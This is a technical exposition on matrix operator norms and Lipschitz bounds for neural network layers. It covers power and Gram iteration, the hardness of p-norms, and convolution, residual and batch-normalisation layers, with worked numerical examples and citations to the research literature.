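The top row is computed from the columns of $W$ and the right-hand column from its rows. The centre entry is the spectral norm. The three remaining entries, at the bottom left, required a search over corners. The entries in the left-hand column, 4, $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.472$ and 6, appeared earlier as the exact Lipschitz constants of the small network that adds the two hidden units. These constants equal the $p \to 1$ norms of $W$ because an input that turns both units on and pushes both upwards reaches the norm.

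Rows and columns play such similar parts because of the transpose rule,

$$\|W\|_{p \to q} = \|W^{\top}\|_{q^{\ast} \to p^{\ast}}.$$

The proof uses the tightness of Hölder's inequality, which means that the $q$-norm of any vector $v$ is the largest value of $y^{\top} v$ over all $y$ with $\|y\|_{q^{\ast}} = 1$. The norm on the left is therefore the largest value of $y^{\top} W x$ over all $x$ of $p$-norm one and all $y$ of $q^{\ast}$-norm one. Because $y^{\top} W x$ is a single number, it equals its transpose $x^{\top} W^{\top} y$. Maximising over $x$ first, then over $y$, gives the norm on the right.

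In particular, $\|W\|_1 = \|W^{\top}\|_\infty$ and $\|W\|_2 = \|W^{\top}\|_2$. Training sends gradients backwards through a layer by multiplying them by $W^{\top}$. By the same rule, a layer that does not lengthen inputs in the p-norm does not lengthen gradients in the $p^{\ast}$-norm.

For a layer with a single output, whose weight matrix is one row $w^{\top}$, the row formula gives $\|w^{\top}\|_{p \to q} = \|w\|_{p^{\ast}}$ for every $q$. Neumayer and colleagues remark that anyone who treats this matrix as a vector must therefore constrain its dual norm. It is easy to constrain the wrong norm in the last layer of a critic. In a network built for the ∞-norm, the 1-norm of the final weights, not their largest entry, must be at most one.

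### The spectral norm and singular values

No comparable formula in the rows or columns gives the spectral norm. It depends on the angles between them as well as on their lengths. Every matrix, though, has a set of mutually perpendicular input directions that it maps to mutually perpendicular output directions, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ are the stretches along those directions. If the unit vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ point along them and $x = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots$, then Pythagoras's theorem gives

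$$\|Wx\|_2^2 = \sigma_1^2 c_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 c_2^2 + \dots \le \sigma_1^2 \left(c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots\right) = \sigma_1^2 \|x\|_2^2,$$

with equality at $x = v_1$. So $\|W\|_2 = \sigma_1$.

The directions $v_i$ are eigenvectors of $W^{\top} W$, and the eigenvalues are the $\sigma_i^2$. For the example,

$$W^{\top} W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $7 \pm \sqrt{13}$, or about 10.606 and 3.394. Their square roots, 3.257 and 1.842, are the longest and shortest radius of the ellipse to which $W$ maps the unit circle. The direction of greatest stretch is about $(0.957, -0.290)$.

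The eigenvalues of $W$ generally differ from its singular values, although the two are easy to confuse. *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines $\sigma_{\max}$ as the maximum eigenvalue of the weight matrix. An eigenvalue's absolute value never exceeds an operator norm that uses the same norm for inputs and outputs, but it can be far smaller. The example matrix has two complex eigenvalues of absolute value 2.449. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 100 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ has no eigenvalue other than zero, but it stretches $(0, 1)$ by a factor of 100.

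### Power iteration

Computing the spectral norm of an $n \times n$ matrix directly takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$, which is a lot to repeat for every layer at every training step. The usual alternative is power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector $x$ and divide it by its Euclidean length.
2. Multiply $x$ by $W$, then multiply the result by $W^{\top}$.
3. Divide the result by its Euclidean length and call it $x$ again.
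4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired, then return $\|Wx\|_2$.

Each round takes two matrix–vector multiplications, so its running time is proportional to the number of weights. The method uses $W$ only to multiply vectors, so if $W$ is a product of two factors, one can apply the factors in turn without forming the product.

To see why it works, write the starting vector as $c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots$ again. Multiplying by $W^{\top} W$ multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. After $k$ rounds the components stand in the ratio

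$$\sigma_1^{2k} c_1 : \sigma_2^{2k} c_2 : \cdots,$$

and the first outgrows the rest. Relative to it, the second shrinks by a factor of $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$ per round. This is the geometric rate that *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) gives, as a ratio of eigenvalues of $W^{\top} W$. The estimate of the norm converges faster than the direction does, because near its maximum the stretch depends on the square of the error in direction. Its error eventually shrinks by about $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^4$ per round, which in the example is roughly a tenth.

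Starting from $(1, 0)$, power iteration gives estimates of 3.162, 3.246 and 3.256, all below the true norm of 3.2566. Each estimate is the stretch of one particular input, and the norm is the maximum over all inputs, so an estimate can never exceed the norm, except through rounding. It equals the norm only when $x$ lies entirely in a direction of greatest stretch. Dividing a matrix by an estimate that is too low leaves its norm slightly above one, which matters when someone relies on the 1-Lipschitz guarantee.

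The method is usually stated with two conditions. The first is that the starting vector has some component along $v_1$. With the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and the start $(0, 1)$, for example, the estimate stays at 1 although the norm is 2. A random start avoids this with probability one. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* also requires the largest eigenvalue to be strictly greater than the others. The method needs this second condition to single out a direction, but not to find the norm. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$, the iteration settles somewhere in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, where the matrix stretches every vector by the same factor. For orthonormal weights with at least as many outputs as inputs, every singular value is 1, so the estimate is exact from the start.

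When $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are nearly equal, the iteration is slow to separate $v_1$ from $v_2$, but this causes only a limited error in the norm, since any $x$ made up of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is stretched by a factor of at least $\sigma_2$. Krylov methods, which combine the vectors from all the rounds instead of keeping only the last, can guarantee high accuracy regardless of ties. According to Guth and colleagues, they reach relative accuracy $\varepsilon$ with high probability after on the order of $\log(n/\varepsilon)/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ multiplications.

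In practice, people run a few rounds of power iteration. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* cites earlier work in which five were enough for fully connected and convolutional layers. During training, people commonly start from the previous step's vector, since the weights have barely changed. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) argues that one round per forward pass is then enough, and that if the true norm jumps by a factor $\rho$, the estimate is too low by at most a factor of $\rho$ until the next update. That bound holds if the estimate was accurate before the jump and is reused unchanged, but it does not hold in general for a new estimate computed from the old vector. For example, if the matrix changes from $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$, its norm stays at 1, but the old vector $(1, 0)$ gives an estimate of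 zero.

The same paper reports a stress test in which the weights suddenly quadrupled and a scale factor based on the estimate rose from 5.8 to 93.8 within the same pass. This is an increase of about 16 times, as expected when two factor matrices are each multiplied by four. Quadrupling the weights does not change their singular directions, so although the method tracked the change in size, the test does not show whether it would track a change in direction.

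*PoLoRA* (2026) describes an optimiser that divides by estimated spectral norms. To guard against a stale vector, it runs eight rounds and then returns the larger of the result and the greatest Euclidean length of any row. This row length is $\|W\|_{2 \to \infty}$, which never exceeds the spectral norm and is at least $1/\sqrt{m}$ of it for a matrix with $m$ rows. In the diagonal example it would give the right answer, 1. The estimate is still a lower bound, but it can no longer collapse to zero.

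### Approaching the spectral norm from above

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, replace the vector with a whole matrix and obtain upper bounds instead. Gram iteration starts with $G_1 = W$ and repeatedly computes $G_{t+1} = G_t^{\top} G_t$. Each step squares all the singular values, so those of $G_t$ are the $\sigma_i$ raised to the power $2^{t-1}$. Taking the Frobenius norm of $G_t$ and undoing the power gives

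$$\|G_t\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}} = \left(\sigma_1^{2^t} + \sigma_2^{2^t} + \dots\right)^{1/2^t} \ge \sigma_1.$$

For $t = 1$ this is the ordinary Frobenius norm. As $t$ grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum, so the bound approaches that value. On the example matrix, the two methods quickly bracket the true value of 3.2566.

| Rounds | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
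| 0 | 3.162 | 3.742 |
| 1 | 3.246 | 3.337 |
| 2 | 3.256 | 3.261 |

In a comparison by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. But each round of Gram iteration multiplies two matrices, which for a layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs takes hundreds of times as many operations as the matrix-vector multiplication in power iteration. The entries also grow so fast that Gram iteration must rescale them every round and carefully undo the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound.

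### Why other exponents are hard

The norm can be computed in polynomial time when $p = 1$, when $q = \infty$, and when $p = q = 2$. Daureen Steinberg conjectured in a 2005 thesis that these are the only such cases. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, settled the case $p = q$ for rational $p$. Unless P = NP, no algorithm computes $\|W\|_p$ to relative error $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ for any rational $p$ other than 1 and 2, even if every entry of $W$ is $-1$, 0 or 1.

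Their proof begins with $\infty \to p$ norms and the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Build a matrix $M$ with one column per vertex and one row per edge, where the row has $+1$ for one end of the edge, $-1$ for the other and zeros elsewhere. An input of $+1$s and $-1$s divides the vertices into two groups. A row returns $\pm 2$ if its edge crosses between the groups and 0 if it does not, so

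$$\|M\|_{\infty \to p} = 2 \cdot (\text{edges in the maximum cut})^{1/p}.$$

In a triangle, a cut can cross at most two of the three edges, and $\|M\|_{\infty \to 1} = 4$. Finding the maximum cut is NP-hard, so computing the norm is too. Jiri Rohn had proved this for $\infty \to 1$ in 2000. Hendrickx and Olshevsky showed that, for every rational $p \ge 1$, the $\infty \to p$ norm is hard even to approximate within some fixed relative error.

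For the p-norm itself, the inputs fill a rounder shape than a cube, and nothing forces the maximum to a corner. The researchers force it by adding rows that compute $x_i + x_{i+1}$ and $x_i - x_{i+1}$, with large weights. For $p > 2$,

$$|a + b|^p + |a - b|^p \le 2^{p-1}\left(|a|^p + |b|^p\right),$$

with equality only if $|a| = |b|$. The new rows therefore respond most strongly to inputs whose entries all have the same absolute value. Among those inputs they respond equally, so the small remaining differences come from $M$ and reveal the maximum cut. For $1 < p < 2$, the transpose rule turns the problem into one with $p^{\ast} > 2$. At $p = 2$ the inequality becomes an equality for all $a$ and $b$, the extra rows favour no direction, and the construction fails, as it has to.

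This theorem concerns answers accurate to within a high power of $1/n$. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan, 2010) extended hardness to much coarser approximations by showing that for $p > 2$ it is NP-hard to approximate the norm within any constant factor. The number 2 also matters when the input and output norms differ. *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami, 2018) explains that for $p \ge q$, constant-factor approximations exist if 2 lies between $q$ and $p$, but otherwise the norm is hard to approximate even within almost polynomial factors. The paper also proves the first hardness result for $p < q$, again when 2 lies outside the interval.

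The norm $\|W\|_{\infty \to 1}$ is NP-hard to compute but fairly easy to bound. It is the largest value of $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, y_i x_j$ when every $x_j$ and $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Replacing each sign with a unit vector, and each product of signs with a dot product, gives a semidefinite program whose optimum is at least the norm. By Grothendieck's inequality, the optimum is larger than the norm by at most a constant factor, and *What Is a Matrix Norm?* places the smallest such constant for real matrices between 1.67 and 1.79.

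### The generalised power method

Boyd (1974), in *The power method for l^p norms*, extended power iteration to other exponents. At a maximum of $\|Wx\|_q / \|x\|_p$ the gradient is zero, and rearranging that condition gives a rule for updating $x$:

1. Compute $y = Wx$.
2. Replace each entry $y_i$ by $\mathrm{sign}(y_i)\,|y_i|^{q-1}$.
3. Multiply the result by $W^{\top}$ to get a vector $z$.
4. Replace each entry $z_j$ by $\mathrm{sign}(z_j)\,|z_j|^{p^{\ast}-1}$, divide by the p-norm, and call the result $x$.

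With $p = q = 2$, both exponents are one, so the replacements change nothing and the method is ordinary power iteration. With $p = q = 3$, starting from $(1, 0)$, the stretches of the example matrix are 3.037, 3.109, 3.137 and 3.143, which approach $\|W\|_3 \approx 3.145$.

The method can also converge to a value below the norm. When $p = \infty$ and $q = 1$, steps 2 and 4 keep only the signs. Starting from $(1, 1)$ gives $y = (-1, 3)$, whose signs are $(-1, 1)$. Multiplying these signs by $W^{\top}$ gives $(2, 2)$, whose signs are $(1, 1)$ again, so the iteration has converged. The stretch it finds is 4, but the norm is 6. Ordinary power iteration converges to too small a value only from exceptional starting points, but for other exponents a whole region of starting points can lead to a local maximum below the norm. Trying several starting points helps, but still gives only lower bounds.

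Higham (1992), in *Estimating the matrix p-norm*, first builds up a good starting vector. The method's operation count is proportional to the number of matrix entries, and it nearly always reaches the requested accuracy. However, it guarantees only that the estimate lies within a factor $n^{1-1/p}$ of the norm. With 100 inputs and $p = 3$, that factor is about 21.5.

Matrices without negative entries are an exception to almost all of this. If the starting vector is positive, every iterate is too, and under mild conditions on the pattern of zeros there is only one positive stationary point, the global maximum. Gautier, Hein and Tudisco (2020), in *Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant*, review the proofs of this result for output exponents no larger than the input exponent and extend the result to some matrices with larger output exponents. *Approximating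 q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) gives an even faster algorithm.

This is also useful outside the later layers of convex networks, where all weights are nonnegative. Replacing every weight by its absolute value never lowers $\|W\|_{p \to q}$, because it removes any cancellation between terms. The norm of the new matrix is therefore an upper bound on the norm of the original, and it can be computed when $p \ge q$. The bound is exact for $p = q = 1$ and $p = q = \infty$, but for exponents in between it may be far too large if the weights have mixed signs.

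Guth and colleagues improved the worst-case guarantees for general matrices by testing the rows themselves as inputs. Suppose $x$ is the unit vector that maximises $\|Wx\|_q$ for some $q > 2$. If $x$ is well aligned with some row, that row is also a good input. If it is aligned with none, every entry of $Wx$ is small, and the spectral norm limits the sum of their squares. Trying all the rows, plus $v_1$, must therefore come close to $\|W\|_{2 \to q}$. With one further test vector, the approach covers every pair of exponents. In the worst case, the result is within a factor of 3.39 of the true norm for matrices with up to 1,000 rows and columns, and within a factor of 11.1 for a million by a million.

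These factors are small for such a hard problem, and on 13 adjacency matrices of real graphs the guaranteed factor for the $2 \to 4$ norm was between 1.33 and 2.60. But such factors are still too large for a deep network. To guarantee a norm of at most 1, a designer would have to divide each matrix by its estimated norm times the factor. If the estimates were accurate, ten layers with a factor of 3.39 each would flatten the function about 200,000 times more than necessary.

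### One bound for every p

Row and column sums give an upper bound for all the exponents in between:

$$\|W\|_p \le \|W\|_1^{1/p} \, \|W\|_\infty^{1 - 1/p}.$$

This is the case of the Riesz–Thorin theorem that protects several norms at once, and it has a short direct proof. Let $C$ be the largest column sum and $R$ the largest row sum. Split each $|w_{ij}|$ into $|w_{ij}|^{1/p^{\ast}} \cdot |w_{ij}|^{1/p}$ and apply Hölder's inequality to one output:

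$$|(Wx)_i| \le \Big(\sum_j |w_{ij}|\Big)^{1/p^{\ast}} \Big(\sum_j |w_{ij}| \, |x_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The first bracket is at most $R$. Raising both sides to the power $p$ and adding up over the outputs gives

$$\|Wx\|_p^p \le R^{\,p-1} \sum_j \Big(\sum_i |w_{ij}|\Big) |x_j|^p \le R^{\,p-1} \, C \, \|x\|_p^p,$$

and the $p$-th root is the bound.

For the example matrix and $p = 3$, the bound is $4^{1/3} \cdot 3^{2/3} \approx 3.302$. The generalised power method gives a lower bound of 3.145, so $\|W\|_3$ lies between 3.145 and 3.302. We can tighten the upper bound if we know the spectral norm. *What Is a Matrix Norm?* notes that the logarithm of $\|W\|_p$ is a convex function of $1/p$, so we can interpolate between any two exponents. Interpolating between 2 and ∞ gives $\|W\|_3 \le \|W\|_2^{2/3} \, \|W\|_\infty^{1/3} \approx 3.169$, which is less than one per cent above the true value. This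 is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the method used to compute the spectral norm never underestimates it.

At $p = 2$ the formula becomes $\|W\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|W\|_1 \|W\|_\infty}$, which bounds the spectral norm without iteration. For the example, the bound is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.464$, which is tighter than the Frobenius norm of 3.742. For an identity matrix, the bound is exact.

If every row sum and every column sum is at most one, both factors of the interpolation bound are at most one, so the matrix's operator norm is at most one for every $p$. Both limits are necessary, because they are exactly the conditions for $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$. Dividing the example matrix by 4 satisfies both. Dividing it by 3.257 brings the norm down to at most one for $p = 2$, but the resulting matrix still stretches $(1, 0)$ by a factor of 1.23 in the 1-norm.

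How far this bound exceeds the true norm depends on the signs of the weights. If a square matrix has no negative entries and all its rows and columns have the same sum, every $p$-norm equals that sum and the bound is exact. With mixed signs, the bound can be loose. For example, a Hadamard matrix has entries $\pm 1$ and perpendicular rows. If it has 1,024 rows, the absolute values in each row and column sum to 1,024, but its spectral norm is only 32. After division by 1,024, its $p$-norm is at most 1 for every $p$, but it shrinks every vector's Euclidean length by a factor of 32.

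Liu and colleagues infer from the standard inequalities between matrix norms, which involve factors of $\sqrt{m}$ and $\sqrt{n}$, that reducing the Lipschitz bound in one norm effectively reduces it in the others. This may hold as a rough guide for training, but the Hadamard matrix shows how far apart the norms can be in a single wide layer. Very few square matrices preserve every Euclidean length and also have absolute row sums of at most one. The squared entries in each row of such a matrix add up to one, so their absolute values can add up to at most one only if the row has a single nonzero entry. The layer can therefore only reorder its inputs and flip some of their signs.

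## Norms of convolutions, skip connections, normalisation and attention

Many layers in image and language models are not given as a plain weight matrix. A convolution is linear, but its matrix is usually too large to write down. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and attention computes its weights from the input. To use the product bound, a designer needs a Lipschitz constant for each of these layers, in the same norms as the layers around it.

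### Convolutions in the 1-norm and the ∞-norm

A convolutional layer takes $c_{in}$ input channels (three for a colour image), each an $n \times n$ grid of values, and outputs $c_{out}$ grids of the same size. It has a separate filter $F_{ij}$, an $h \times w$ grid of weights, for each output channel $i$ and input channel $j$. To compute one value of output channel $i$, the layer multiplies the nearby values in every input channel $j$ by the weights of $F_{ij}$ and adds up the results. It uses the same weights at every position.

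*Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the matrix size for a typical first convolutional layer with 64 output channels and 7 × 7 filters, applied to a 224 × 224 colour image. The matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns, but its nonzero entries are all copies of 9,408 filter weights.

Gouk and colleagues use this repetition to find the row and column sums without building the matrix. Suppose that the filters wrap around at the edges of the image, an arrangement called circular padding. The matrix row for one value of output channel $i$ then contains every weight of $F_{i1}, F_{i2}, \dots$ exactly once. The column for one value of input channel $j$ contains every weight of $F_{1j}, F_{2j}, \dots$ exactly once. If $s_{ij}$ is the sum of the absolute weights in $F_{ij}$, then

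$$\|W\|_1 = \max_j \sum_i s_{ij}, \qquad \|W\|_\infty = \max_i \sum_j s_{ij}.$$

The layer therefore has the same 1-norm and ∞-norm as the small matrix of the $s_{ij}$, whatever the size of the image.

Most practical networks pad the image with zeros instead. The matrix rows and columns for positions near the edges then lose some weights, but the formulas stay exact as long as the image is large enough for some position to use the whole filter. If the layer skips positions (a stride above one), the ∞-norm formula still holds because each output uses every weight, but the 1-norm formula becomes an upper bound because each input value is multiplied by only some of the weights.

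### The spectral norm and the reshaped kernel

Power iteration needs only multiplications by $W$ and $W^{\top}$, and deep learning libraries already provide both. Multiplying by $W$ is running the convolution without its bias, and multiplying by $W^{\top}$ is running the transposed convolution, which sends each output value back through the same weights to the inputs that contributed to it. Gouk and colleagues alternate the two on a single image-shaped array, which takes little compute compared with processing a batch of training images. The method accounts for padding and stride automatically.

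A common shortcut arranges the filter weights (the kernel) into a matrix $R$ with one row per output channel and $hw\,c_{in}$ columns, and uses the spectral norm of $R$ as the layer's norm. The two norms generally differ. For the one-dimensional filter $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ with one input and one output channel, $R$ is a single row of Euclidean length 1, so its spectral norm is 1. But with circular padding, the layer maps a constant signal $(c, c, \dots, c)$ to $(\sqrt{3}c, \sqrt{3}c, \dots, \sqrt{3}c)$, stretching it by $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. No signal is stretched more, because every absolute row and column sum of the layer's full matrix is $\sqrt{3}$.

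On a signal of six values, power iteration starting from a single nonzero value gives estimates of 1, 1.584 and 1.697. The first estimate equals the reshaped norm, which for one channel measures only the response to an isolated value, not the sum of overlapping responses to neighbouring values.

A short argument shows how large the error can be. The output at position $u$ is $R\,p_u$, where $p_u$ is the patch of the input under the filter. Each input value lies in at most $hw$ patches, so

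$$\|Wx\|_2^2 = \sum_u \|R\,p_u\|_2^2 \le \|R\|_2^2 \sum_u \|p_u\|_2^2 \le hw\,\|R\|_2^2\,\|x\|_2^2.$$

In the other direction, an image that is zero outside one patch already gives an output at least as long as $R\,p_u$. Together,

$$\|R\|_2 \le \|W\|_2 \le \sqrt{hw}\,\|R\|_2.$$

The filter $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ reaches the upper limit, and $(0, 1, 0)$, which copies its input, reaches the lower one. The reshaped norm can underestimate the convolution's norm but never overestimates it, so dividing by it can leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1. For ten layers of 3 × 3 filters, this division guarantees only a constant of at most $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

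Singla and Feizi measured both norms for the first layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The norm of the reshaped kernel is about 4.1, while the layer's true norm is 15.92 under circular padding, so dividing the weights by the reshaped kernel's norm would leave a layer that still stretches some inputs by a factor of 3.9.

The shortcut of using the reshaped kernel's norm in place of the convolution's came from early work on spectral penalties and from spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed for GANs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes spectral normalisation as dividing by the norm of the true convolution, but the original method used the norm of the reshaped kernel. Code described as constraining a convolution's spectral norm may therefore constrain the reshaped kernel's norm instead, so it is worth checking.

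### Exact values and upper bounds for convolutions

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) gives all the singular values exactly for circular padding. With one channel, a circular convolution turns a wave of any frequency into a wave of the same frequency, changing only its height and position. The waves are perpendicular, so the factors by which their heights change are the singular values. For the filter $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$, the factor at frequency $\omega$ is $|1 + 2\cos\omega|/\sqrt{3}$, which is largest at $\omega = 0$, the constant signal. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same fact for a quick check. In a one-channel layer, the sum of the filter weights is a lower bound on the norm, and equals it if all the weights are positive.

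With several channels, each frequency has a small $c_{out} \times c_{in}$ matrix instead of a single factor. The spectral norm of the layer is the largest spectral norm among these $n^2$ matrices. Sedghi and colleagues compute these norms in two lines of Python using NumPy. For $m$ input and $m$ output channels, this takes on the order of $n^2m^2(m + \log n)$ operations, compared with $n^6m^3$ for the full matrix. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) removes the logarithm by calculating the small matrices directly from the filter weights. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) trains the frequency factors themselves, so finding the exact norm takes almost no computation.

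These values can be too small for layers with zero padding. The filter that computes $x_i - x_{i+1}$ on a signal of three values has norm 1.732 with circular padding but 1.802 with zero padding. The circular norm only accounts for waves that fit around the signal a whole number of times. With three values, this excludes the fastest alternation, $+1, -1, +1, \dots$, which this filter amplifies most. For a filter of width $k$, adding $k - 1$ zeros before wrapping the signal around prevents opposite edges from interacting. The zero-padded matrix is then a submatrix of the larger circular matrix, whose norm is therefore a valid upper bound. In the example, this bound is 2.

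Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, instead correct the circular bound from Gram iteration. After $t$ steps, in their numbering, multiplying it by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 - \alpha}\right)^{2^{-t}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2^t \lfloor k/2 \rfloor}{n},$$

makes it valid for zero padding, provided that $\alpha < 1$. With 3 × 3 filters, 32 × 32 images and $t = 3$, this adds less than 4%. A similar factor lets them compute the bound on a small grid and apply it to a large image.

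They also run Gram iteration directly on the filters by repeatedly convolving the kernel with itself. The amount of computation then does not depend on the image size, although the kernel nearly doubles in width at each round. In their tests on random zero-padded layers, six rounds gave accurate upper bounds, while 100 rounds of power iteration could still give estimates noticeably below the true norm.

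Singla and Feizi's bound takes even less computation. Besides $R$, they arrange the kernel into three other matrices, for instance by moving the filter's height from the columns to the rows. Each satisfies the same inequality, so $\sqrt{hw}$ times the smallest of the four norms is an upper bound. In ResNet-18 it was 1.8 times the true norm for the first layer and between 1.02 and 1.55 times for the other sixteen. It took at most 0.034 seconds per layer, while the Fourier method took up to 15.8 seconds. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) shows that bounds of this kind also hold with zero padding.

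Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, replace the four matrix norms with one norm of the kernel $K$ as a four-dimensional array. This norm, $\|K\|_\sigma$, is the largest absolute value of

$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} K_{abcd}\, u_a v_b s_c t_d$$

over complex unit vectors $u$, $v$, $s$ and $t$. It never exceeds the norm of any reshaped matrix, and $\sqrt{hw}\,\|K\|_\sigma$ is still an upper bound on the layer's norm. To compute it, Grishina and colleagues update one vector at a time while holding the other three fixed. Like the generalised power method for p-norms, this can stop at a local maximum, and the supposed upper bound may then be too low. They recommend several random starts, which makes failure less likely but does not rule it out.

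| Method | Result for the spectral norm | Padding | Work grows with image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaped kernel alone | too low by a factor of up to √(hw) | any | no |
| Power iteration by convolution | approaches from below | any | yes |
| Fourier transform | exact | circular | yes |
| Gram iteration on the filters | upper bound | zero | no |
| √(hw) times the smallest of four reshaped norms | upper bound | any | no |
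| √(hw) times the array norm | upper bound if the search finds the maximum | any | no |

The bounds in the table assume a stride of one. A larger stride only deletes some outputs, so the upper bounds still hold.

### Skip connections

A residual block computes $x + g(x)$, where $g$ is usually a few layers with activations between them. By the triangle inequality, its Lipschitz constant is at most $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(g)$ in any norm. This is the best bound possible from $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ alone, since $g(x) = cx$ with $c > 0$ gives exactly $1 + c$. Constraining every matrix inside $g$ is therefore not enough to make the block 1-Lipschitz. For fifty stacked blocks with 1-Lipschitz branches $g$, the bound is $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$.

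One repair is to average the two branches instead of adding them:

$$(1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,g(x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If $g$ is 1-Lipschitz, the average of $x$ and $g(x)$ is also 1-Lipschitz in every norm. The drawback is that the average loses slope wherever the two branches do not change in the same way. In a region where $g$ is constant, an equal average halves every distance, and ten such blocks in a row shrink distances by a factor of 1,024.

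Another repair gives $g$ a special form. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use the layer

$$\Phi(x) = x - \tau W^{\top} \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2},$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate, is 1-Lipschitz and never decreases. This layer is 1-Lipschitz in the 2-norm, and networks built from such layers can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in that norm on a bounded region.

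As in LipSDP, an input change $\Delta x$ changes the hidden units by $\Delta v = W\Delta x$ before the activation and by some $\Delta h$ after it, with $\Delta v^{\top}\Delta h \ge \|\Delta h\|_2^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\|\Delta x - \tau W^{\top}\Delta h\|_2^2 &= \|\Delta x\|_2^2 - 2\tau\,\Delta v^{\top}\Delta h + \tau^2\|W^{\top}\Delta h\|_2^2 \\
&\le \|\Delta x\|_2^2 - \tau\left(2 - \tau\|W\|_2^2\right)\|\Delta h\|_2^2.
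\end{aligned}$$

The condition on $\tau$ makes the last term nonpositive. In one dimension with $W = 1$, $b = 0$, ReLU and the largest permitted step, $\tau = 2$, the layer computes $x - 2\max(0, x) = -|x|$, whose slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at 0. With $\tau = 3$, the slope for positive inputs would be $-2$, so the layer would not be 1-Lipschitz. Underestimating $\|W\|_2$ allows $\tau$ to be too large in this way, so it is better to set $\tau$ from an upper bound on the norm.

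The expression $W^{\top}\sigma(Wx + b)$ is the gradient of a convex function, and the layer takes one gradient descent step on that function. When two points follow the negative gradient of a convex function continuously, the Euclidean distance between them never increases, and the same holds for a single step that is short enough.

The argument depends on the 2-norm because it expands a squared length into dot products, then moves $W^{\top}$ from one side of a dot product to the other, where it becomes $W$. In other norms the result can fail for every step size. For example, with $W = (1, 1, 1)$ and ReLU, the layer's matrix has $1 - \tau$ on the diagonal and $-\tau$ elsewhere where the hidden unit is active. Its absolute row sums are therefore $|1 - \tau| + 2\tau$, which exceeds one for every positive $\tau$. At $\tau = 2/3$, the largest step the Euclidean condition allows, the layer is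 a reflection and preserves every Euclidean length, but its norm is $5/3$ for $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$. Averaging is the safer repair in those norms.

The SLL layer, which Brau and colleagues list among current designs, gives each hidden unit its own step size. For unit $i$, it replaces $\|W\|_2^2$ with the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of $WW^{\top}$, so it doesn't need to estimate a spectral norm.

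### Normalisation and pooling

Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard size. After training, it computes

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt{v_i + \varepsilon}} + \beta_i,$$

where the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $v_i$ are fixed numbers estimated from the training data, $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is an affine layer with a diagonal matrix, so its norm for every $p$ is the largest value of $|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{v_i + \varepsilon}$. The layer is 1-Lipschitz only if $|\gamma_i| \le \sqrt{v_i + \varepsilon}$ for every channel.

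In ordinary training, the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation can easily exceed 1. If a channel has variance 0.01 and $\gamma_i = 1$, batch normalisation multiplies differences in that channel by almost 10. It tends to undo a norm limit on the preceding layer because it enlarges the channels that the limit has made small. A designer can limit $\gamma_i$ directly, or multiply the diagonal matrix into the preceding weights and constrain the product. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch, so each example also affects the outputs for the others, which the diagonal formula does not describe.

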